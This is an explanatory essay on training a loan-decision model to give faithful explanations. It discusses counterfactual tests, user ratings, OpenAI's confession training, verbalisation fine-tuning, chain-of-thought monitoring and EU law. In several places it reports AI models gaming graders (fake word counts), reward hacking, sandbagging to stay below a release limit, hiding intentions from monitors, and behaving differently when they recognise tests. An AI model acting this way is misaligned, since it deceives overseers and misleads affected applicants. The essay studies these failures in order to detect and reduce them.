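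If a model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, but its explanation attributes the refusal to their telephone area code, the explanation could still pass a prediction test that compares applicants from different places, because both codes vary with location. Deleting only the postcode would expose the error, because someone who had read the explanation would still expect a refusal, while the model would no longer refuse. Tests that change one item are better at separating related factors, but they can only separate factors the developer has thought of.

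Changing one item at a time can also miss an item's influence when another item would be enough for a refusal. Suppose a second applicant has a debt ratio of 60 percent, and the model would refuse her for either her debts or her postcode. Deleting the postcode doesn't change the decision because her debts are still too high, and lowering the debt ratio doesn't change it because of the postcode. Both tests show no influence, so a reward for matching mentions would favour an explanation that names neither. Changing both together would reveal their influence, but an application with ten items has 1,023 possible sets of changes. The bank could test likely pairs, but it would have to accept some errors.

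### Adding users' ratings

The bank can't learn from a test of behaviour whether an explanation is clear, considerate or useful, but applicants can judge those qualities. None of these five projects combined its test with ratings from users. Cheah and colleagues did not measure human preferences, and the further rewards they propose for future work are meant to preserve task performance.

The bank could combine the two in more than one way. Suppose the test gives explanation B 1 point and explanation A none, while applicants' ratings give A 1 point and B none. The model can also write a kinder version of B, which names the postcode, says that the debts made no difference and explains how to complain. It passes the test and gets a rating of 0.6. The simplest reward adds the test result and the rating. A stricter one is

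$$r = t\,(1 + u),$$

where t is 1 if the explanation passes the test and 0 if it fails, and u is the rating from 0 to 1. An explanation that fails then earns nothing, however much applicants like it. If the model starts by writing each explanation a third of the time, the formula for the best solution with β = 0.5 gives these shares:

| Explanation | Test | Rating | Share with ratings only | Share with the sum | Share with the stricter reward |
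|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: debt ratio, 36 percent | 0 | 1 | 63% | 19% | 3% |
| B: postcode | 1 | 0 | 9% | 19% | 22% |
| Kinder version of B | 1 | 0.6 | 28% | 62% | 75% |

With the sum, A does as well as B because its rating makes up for failing the test. A larger weight on the test would reduce this effect, but the bank would have to guess how large. With the stricter reward, ratings influence only the choice among explanations that pass. Meta's researchers suggested a similar rule for combining hearts with helpfulness.

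If the decision is final and the deciding model stays fixed, the engineer can run the tests once per application and score any number of explanations against the results. A reward model trained on earlier ratings would supply u, since no applicant can rate thousands of drafts.

But adding ratings makes weaknesses in the test more dangerous. Suppose the test only checks that the explanation includes the word "postcode" and leaves out the debts. The model could then pass with the false statement "Your postcode made no difference, and we applied our usual standards." If applicants found this reassuring and gave it a rating of 1, it would earn 2 points, more than any of the other three explanations. If it were added to the table at the same starting frequency, it would end up as 62 percent of all replies under the stricter reward. A prediction test would catch it, because a reader would expect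 the application to be refused even without the postcode. The bank should therefore establish that its test is hard to fool before it lets ratings decide among the explanations that pass.

Users could also help choose the tests. When the applicant asks what debt ratio would have been low enough, she identifies a claim that needs checking. Her rating could not answer that question, but the engineer can answer it by rerunning the model.

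## Can a model be rewarded separately for admitting what it did?

If a model explains its decision to the applicant and reports what it did in the same text, that text gets a single score, so training discourages any admission that lowers the score. A developer can ask for two texts instead. The first goes to the applicant, and her approval can count towards its reward. The second tells the developer what the model did and is rewarded only for honesty. If the second text has no effect on the reward for the first, admitting something doesn't reduce the model's reward.

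When the bank's reward model penalised any mention of a postcode, the model got the most reward by using the postcode and citing debts. If the bank rewards a separate report, the model can still cite the debts to the applicant, and it gets more reward by telling the bank that it used the postcode. The applicant still gets explanation A, but the bank learns that it is false and can correct it. The bank shouldn't train on applicants' ratings of these reports, because the model would then be rewarded for reports that applicants approve of, as it is for explanations.

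### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its leading models at the time, to write a second text, called a confession, on request after its answer. A confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and judges whether the answer met each one. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the judgements are, and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

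In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making the counts correct, which could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model reported that its answer had not followed this instruction.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in its training, designed to provoke it into breaking instructions, inventing facts, reward hacking and scheming (secretly working towards a goal of its own). On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. If the model had broken instructions in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

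### Why honesty might be the easier way to earn the reward

The reward model for confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, argue that the truth is usually easier to tell convincingly than a lie. They imagine a programming task that the model has a 10 percent chance of solving properly and a 50 percent chance of passing by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on the task. A false denial might also fool the confession reward model half the time. But the model can support an admission by pointing to the code that cheats, and if this convinces the reward model more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more confession reward than denying it.

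OpenAI tested this with the same weak judge for both answers and confessions. The tasks required each sentence to have a set number of words, and the judge was poor at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

A miscounted sentence is easy to check once someone points it out, but the text doesn't show whether a postcode influenced the decision. Suppose the bank's judge sees only the application and the model's replies. It accepts a true admission about the postcode as true 60 percent of the time, and a denial that cites the 36 percent debt ratio 80 percent of the time. If the model initially writes each reply half the time, training with β = 0.5 raises the denial's share to 60 percent. If the judge also sees the engineer's reruns, and so accepts the admission 95 percent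 of the time and the denial 5 percent, training raises the admission's share to 86 percent.

OpenAI reports that confession training works without labels showing whether the model followed its instructions, which makes it practical to add to ordinary training. This is plausible for admissions that come with evidence, but less convincing when a confession claims that nothing went wrong, because the judge can confirm this only by searching the whole answer for faults.

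### What a confession can leave out

OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not recognise its mistake. This suggests that few of them were deliberate lies, but it doesn't help the applicant. A reward for honesty can only bring out what the model is able to report, and the bank's model might have no usable information about how the postcode affected its decision.

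In a confession, the model also reports whether it followed its instructions, whereas the applicant wants to know why it refused her. If the bank forbids using postcodes, an honest confession should mention any breach of that rule. Without such a rule, the model could refuse her because of her postcode and truthfully report that it had followed every instruction. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what developers ask about but omit what they didn't think to ask.

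They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure to meet a goal, rather than say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the model seldom accused itself falsely even before training.

Confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The instructions said that the developers would not release the model if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Such a confession describes the behaviour correctly but omits the reason, which an explanation has to include.

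Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of particular behaviour. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. They attribute this to the tests, which measure influences rather than wrongdoing. But the bank needs to detect exactly this kind of influence when a postcode affects an answer.

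### Evidence from outside OpenAI

No outside group appears to have repeated OpenAI's training, but several papers from 2026 are relevant to whether it would work elsewhere. *Split Personality Training* (2026) argues that confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the model's ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. It instead trains a small set of extra weights to do the honest reporting, and the developer switches these off while the model answers. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing weights, because the confession can then draw on the internal activity that produced the answer, but they have not yet tested how much this helps.

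The same paper describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, an earlier method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The trained models also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Such transfer would matter a lot to the bank because it can't train its model on every factor that might influence a decision. But Cheah and colleagues found much less transfer when they trained models to disclose one kind of influence and tested them on another.

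Asking for a separate report may achieve little without the training. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a scenario in which a model might hide that a request to another program was still pending. The researcher asked for a structured record in the same output as the answer, and the record mirrored the answer. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, since OpenAI trained its model and asked for the confession after the answer.

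*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a description of a situation and asked how they would behave in it. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, and they understated harmful behaviour. Their answers about AI assistants in general had a higher correlation, 0.16, which suggests that the models were drawing on general knowledge about assistants. Predicting behaviour from a description is harder than reporting on an answer the model has just written, so the test is better evidence about untrained self-knowledge than about confessions.

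Models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models about traits they hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. On four of these traits, with 40 questions for each, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 percent of the time, while two Qwen models did so 2.5 percent of the time or less. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted fault gave a specific and alarming confession, and the wording of the question largely determined its details. Confession rates for models that did have implanted faults also varied greatly with the question.

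If the bank asked its model "Did the postcode count against her?", the question alone might therefore prompt a yes. To check, the bank would need to ask the same question about applications where the reruns showed that the postcode had no effect, and count the false confessions. OpenAI's reward penalises inaccurate self-accusation, so a model trained with it should make fewer false confessions than a Llama model without that training.

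### Teaching disclosure before the reward

Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer can also teach a model to disclose influences in its chain of thought. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call this verbalisation fine-tuning in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They look for questions where a cue changes the model's answer but the model doesn't acknowledge this in its reasoning. They then have another model edit the reasoning the original model wrote without the cue, so that it acknowledges the cue and gives the cued answer. The original model learns to imitate the edited text. For the bank, the edited reasoning might be that the applicant's income and debts are acceptable, but that she should be refused because of her postcode.

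The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and taught it to disclose two kinds of cue. They then used reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward, which gave points for the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. The reward ignored the reasoning, so the model had nothing to gain or lose directly by admitting a cue's influence. Their main measure is the share of all answers that follow a cue without admitting it:

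$$\text{ECR} = (1 - \text{verbalisation rate}) \times \text{cue influence rate}.$$

ECR stands for effective cue influence rate. The cue influence rate is how often a cue determines the answer. The verbalisation rate is the share of those cases in which the reasoning includes an admission of the cue's influence. The table gives averages for the five kinds of cue that the model had not learned to disclose.

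| Training before reinforcement learning | Verbalisation rate, before → after reinforcement learning | ECR, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

Training the model to ignore cues looked best at first, but reinforcement learning with the faulty reward undid this, and the model then almost never disclosed the cues. With verbalisation fine-tuning, disclosure became more common during reinforcement learning. Turpin and colleagues think a model that already mentions cues can more easily learn to exploit them through its stated reasoning. This fits the formula for the best solution, under which training can only strengthen text of a kind the model already writes.

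The unchanged ECR of 6 percent does not reflect how much the model's answers got worse. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues over 99 percent of the time, so nearly every answer to a question with a cue was wrong. Verbalisation fine-tuning made the problem visible but did not prevent it, and OpenAI says the same of confessions.

The disclosures also became less useful. Before reinforcement learning, many of them gave both the cued answer and the one the model would otherwise have chosen. Afterwards, most mentioned only that there was a hint. Towards the end of training, the model claimed almost every time that the cue had influenced it. This did little harm in the experiment, because cues nearly always influenced the answer. But a bank using a model that did this would falsely tell many applicants that their postcodes had counted against them.

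*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found a 5-point gain from the method, which looks weak beside these results. It measured the gain in G-mean, which also counts false alarms, but that doesn't explain the gap. Before reinforcement learning, Turpin and colleagues' model disclosed 43 percent of influences and avoided false alarms 97 percent of the time, which gives a G-mean of about 65 percent. A model that discloses 8 percent of influences can score at most 28 percent, so the gain in their own experiment was at least 36 points. The models and some of the cues differed between the two papers, so how well the method works probably depends on both. The paper that found the 5-point gain was also testing the method as a rival to its own.

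### Leaving the chain of thought unrewarded

Although disclosure in the chain of thought is useful, Turpin and colleagues advise against training a model on the verdicts of a monitor that reads its reasoning, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks honest and penalising reasoning that looks bad. OpenAI gives the same warning, because strong pressure on the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

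OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September 2026 now recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and don't bind other developers, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

A confession fits this rule well because the developer can reward honesty in a separate text and leave the reasoning alone. Counterfactual Simulation Training fits it less well because its simulator has to read the reasoning, though the method has a better target than the appearance of honesty.

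Developers can also check whether the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* measures how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and finds that reinforcement learning at the current scale of leading models doesn't appear to make these predictions much worse. The predictions improve when the model is asked follow-up questions and the monitor reads its reasoning about those too. OpenAI now publishes such measurements for several of its models, including GPT-5.4, and has released much of the test material so that other developers can measure their own models.

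Applicants' ratings can affect the model's hidden reasoning, even though applicants normally see and rate only the final explanation. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* reports that training against a monitor that sees only a model's outputs can still make its chain of thought less revealing. Two changes to the training reduced this problem in two of three settings, with no loss of performance on the task. The experiments used an automated monitor, so they don't show how strong the effect would be with users' ratings. But a thumbs-up also rewards only the output, and a thumbs-up for explanation A doesn't reward the model for continuing to mention the postcode in its reasoning.

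The bank therefore can't assume that training left the chain of thought unchanged just because no applicant rated it. Training only a separate explainer on the ratings would avoid the problem. If one model has to do both jobs, the engineer should compare how often its reasoning mentions the postcode before and after training, in applications where his reruns show that the postcode mattered.

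## What can be guaranteed about an explanation's truthfulness?

No matter how the bank trains its model, it may want to promise applicants that they can rely on the explanations. Good ratings can't support that promise, even if every applicant rates carefully and honestly, but tests of the model's behaviour can support a weaker promise about how often explanations fail in cases like those tested.

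### Why ratings cannot single out the true explanation

The argument has four steps:

1. An applicant's rating depends on what she sees, and on what she already knows and wants. She sees the decision and the explanation, but not what produced the decision.
2. Two models can make the same decisions and write the same explanations while relying on different factors.
3. Applicants would then rate both models alike, so both would earn the same reward.
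4. If the explanations are true of only one of the models, the ratings cannot favour that one.

Suppose the bank has two models. The debt model refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 35 percent, and the postcode model refuses anyone from a list of postcodes. This month, every applicant from those postcodes has a ratio above 35 percent and no other applicant does, so the models make identical decisions. With either model, the applicant with the ratio of 36 percent gets explanation A, which attributes the refusal to debt. The explanation is true of the debt model and false of the postcode model, but she has no reason to rate it differently for one than for the other.

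The average reward of a model M is

$$R(M) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[u\big(x,\, d_M(x),\, e_M(x)\big)\right],$$

where x is an application, d and e are the model's decision and explanation, and u is the applicant's rating. The formula has no term for what caused the decision. If d and e are the same for every application, R is the same too. The penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't help either, because it compares the probabilities of texts, and these two models write the same texts.

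The problem would remain if applicants came to prefer explanation B, because training would then teach the debt model to blame postcodes as well. Applicants rate the text of an explanation, but its faithfulness, as Cheah and colleagues point out, also depends on the particular model it explains. An edit that changes one model's answer may not change another's, so nobody can write one list of correct explanations and use it for every model.

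The conclusion is only that ratings give no advantage to the faithful model. Training might still produce a faithful model, for instance because the model already tended to report its reasons accurately. The conclusion also depends on the two models writing the same text. When one model can choose between a false reason that users like and a true one that they dislike, ratings can favour the false one.

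### What users learn by comparing cases

The first step is the easiest to dispute, because users sometimes see more than one decision. If the applicant learns that a colleague in another district got the loan with a debt ratio of 45 percent, explanation A will no longer make sense to her. A consumer group that collected a thousand refusal letters might find the pattern in the postcodes. The bank could also offer a page where applicants change their figures and see the new decision. The applicant would try a ratio of 20 percent, get another refusal, and probably withdraw her thumbs-up.

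In all these cases her rating depends partly on how the model behaves, so the debt model and the postcode model no longer receive the same reward. The argument therefore applies only to models that behave the same on every case users compare. This limits the argument considerably when the page reruns the real model.

Follow-up questions help less than they seem to. If she asks whether 20 percent would have been low enough, the postcode model can answer yes whether or not that is true, and she only gets another sentence to rate. She learns about the model's behaviour only if the answer comes from rerunning the model with that figure.

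Ordinary users also have little opportunity to compare a model's explanation with its other decisions. Most applicants see only one decision, and Chen and colleagues call reading a model's explanation of every input an inefficient and tedious way to learn how it behaves. Some comparisons would also make a faithful explanation look false. In Chen and colleagues' example, a model whose explanation says that omnivores can use chopsticks would seem to contradict itself if it answered that pigs can't, but it might not classify pigs as omnivores.

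Related factors are even harder to tell apart. Users who compare letters from different districts cannot tell whether a model uses postcodes or telephone area codes. The objection is therefore a weak defence of a thumbs-up button under a single letter, though a much stronger one of a system that shows people reruns of the model.

### Reporting what the model knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with facts about the world. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looked fine whatever happened. The model's internal state may contain information about the tampering that the people watching the footage don't have.

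Suppose the cameras guard a diamond. The developer trains a reporter, an added component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the correct answers for simple scenes that they fully understand. Two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** reports what the model represents as true.
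- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and reports that.

In the simple scenes, people's beliefs are correct, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

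The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that even if the training answers contain no mistakes, training doesn't favor a model that gives true answers over a "human simulator", which gives the answers people think are true. If the training answers do contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it repeats the mistakes.

Explanation A is what a human simulator would write about the refused loan, because a loan officer would also blame the debts. If the bank trained the model only on refusals that loan officers explain correctly, both kinds of reporter would pass. Their explanations would differ only when the real reason was one no loan officer would expect.

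The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to tell the reporters apart by something other than their answers in training. It rewards reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the model's internal state, since a reporter that ignores what people can't see should score badly. But a human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary as required without reflecting the truth. Where simulating a person is much simpler than translating the model's knowledge, this trick is also simpler than translating, so a preference for simple reporters would not help.

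A contributor to *Article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, disputes that imperfect rewards must fail. The contributor argues that rewards strengthen particular internal processes and that the resulting model need not exploit every error in the reward, so a reward that can't judge honesty in every situation might still produce an honest reporter. This is a reasonable point about what is likely, but a developer who wanted a guarantee would still need some way to find out whether training had produced an honest reporter.

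The bank's engineer can rerun an application with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes, whereas nobody can replay a burglary with the cameras intact. He can therefore get correct answers in cases where a loan officer would be wrong, and training on those answers penalises a human simulator. This works only for factors he thinks of changing.

The bank's model may also contain no usable record of what drove its decision, a difficulty the diamond example leaves out. Even if there is a record, it may not fit human terms. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The bank's model might combine postcode, rent and years at the same address into one internal measure of risk with no ordinary name. "Your postcode counted against you" would then be a rough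 translation of that measure's effect.

### What a run of successful tests shows

The bank can still measure how often explanations fail. It draws refusals at random and has the model explain each one. For each refusal, the engineer then changes one item, chosen at random from a fixed list, and reruns the model. An explanation fails if it would have led a reader to expect the wrong result. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

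$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, 300 straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty. One failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent, and a bound of 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Current methods are far from failure rates this low. Even Cheah and colleagues' best result would mean dozens of failures in 300 tests.

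The bound applies to refusals as a group and reveals little about any particular applicant's explanation. If the bank refuses 50,000 people a year, a failure rate of 1 percent means 500 misleading explanations. Those failures may also be concentrated among one kind of applicant. Suppose the postcode decides one refusal in 200, and the model gives a false reason in all of those cases and no others. The failure rate is then at most 0.5 percent, and the model has at least a 22 percent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. The bank could truthfully announce a rate below 1 percent while everyone refused over a postcode received a false explanation. To guarantee those applicants anything, the bank would need 300 successful tests on refusals that the postcode decided, and it would have to rerun about 60,000 refusals to find that many.

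The tests must also be independent. If the engineer makes ten changed versions of each of 30 applications, he has 300 results. But if all the versions of an application tend to succeed or fail together, he has learned little more than he would from 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10 percent.

Even a correctly calculated bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way as those tested. If the engineer changed only postcodes, debts and incomes, the bound doesn't cover surnames, and Cheah and colleagues found little transfer from one kind of influence to another. The bound may also no longer hold if the applicants change, such as when the bank opens branches in a new region.

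The bound no longer applies after further training, because training changes the model, so a bank that updates its model every month needs new tests after each update. The bank also can't train on the 300 cases and then count success on them as evidence, because the model may have learned only those cases.

A model that can recognise a test could pass it and behave differently with real applicants, even without any plan to deceive. Real applications always include a postcode, so a blank in that field marks the engineer's rerun as a test. Training that rewards good results on such reruns could teach the model to treat them as a special case. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to treat 2 percent of its users differently based on background information in the conversation, so models can pick up signals of this kind. The engineer could make tests harder to spot by swapping in another real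 postcode and mixing the reruns with ordinary applications, but he couldn't rule out that some other detail identified them as tests.

### Is there always one true reason?

So far the refusal has had a single cause. The refusal of the applicant with a debt ratio of 60 percent had two, and each was sufficient on its own, which is why changing one item at a time showed no influence. An explanation that named only her debts would be true but incomplete, and she might spend years paying them off and still be refused. She needs to know that either factor would have been enough.

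Such cases also show how far the argument about ratings extends. Two simple programs might both stop as soon as they find a reason to refuse, but one checks debts first and the other checks postcodes first.

| Application | Decision of both programs | Reason found when debts come first | Reason found when postcodes come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debts, listed postcode | Refuse | Debts | Postcode |
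| High debts, other postcode | Refuse | Debts | Debts |
| Low debts, listed postcode | Refuse | Postcode | Postcode |
| Low debts, other postcode | Approve | None | None |

The two programs make the same decision on every possible application. One refused the applicant with high debts and a listed postcode because of her debts, and the other because of her postcode, but an engineer could only discover this difference by reading the code, not by rerunning the programs. A language model has no such list of checks to read, and it may weigh both factors at once, in which case the question of which one caused the refusal might have no answer.

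According to Cheah and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that many tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and not whether the explanation matches the mechanism behind them. The table supports this distinction. If both programs told the applicant "your debts were too high, and your postcode would also have been enough", the statement would fit every decision that either program could make. But only one of the programs would have reached its reasons in that order. Cheah and colleagues accept that their own method has this limitation, and describe measured influence as a proxy for what happens inside the model.

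The proxy is enough for many purposes. Chen and colleagues chose to study prediction because people use explanations to form expectations about a model, and these expectations help them decide when to rely on it and can reveal a bias against a group. The applicant wants to know what she would have to change, and the answer is the same for both programs. A regulator who wanted to know whether the postcode can lead to a refusal would also get the same answer for both.

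An explanation that predicts a model's decisions well may stop doing so when the system or its inputs change in ways that nobody tested. Suppose explanations based on the postcode had predicted the bank model's decisions well, but the model was actually using telephone area codes. If the bank removed the postcode from its forms, the model would go on refusing the same people. Someone who has to repair the model needs to know which factor it uses, but an applicant deciding whether to pay off her debts usually only needs to know what would change the result.

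### What EU law requires

European law mainly requires an explanation to describe what the system did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the full judgment in the Austrian phone case (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A formula is not enough, but a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is what the engineer's reruns provide. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, where other EU law doesn't already grant one, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. It covers most systems the Act lists as high-risk, and these include credit scoring, as Mondaq's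 *IA Act banque et assurance* explains. Its starting date is less clear. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) doesn't name Article 86 among the provisions it postpones. But it does postpone the rules that classify such systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then. Neither law makes the applicant's satisfaction the test of an explanation. Her thumbs-up or thumbs-down would not change the accuracy of explanation B, or the fact that explanation A cites a factor that did not decide her case.
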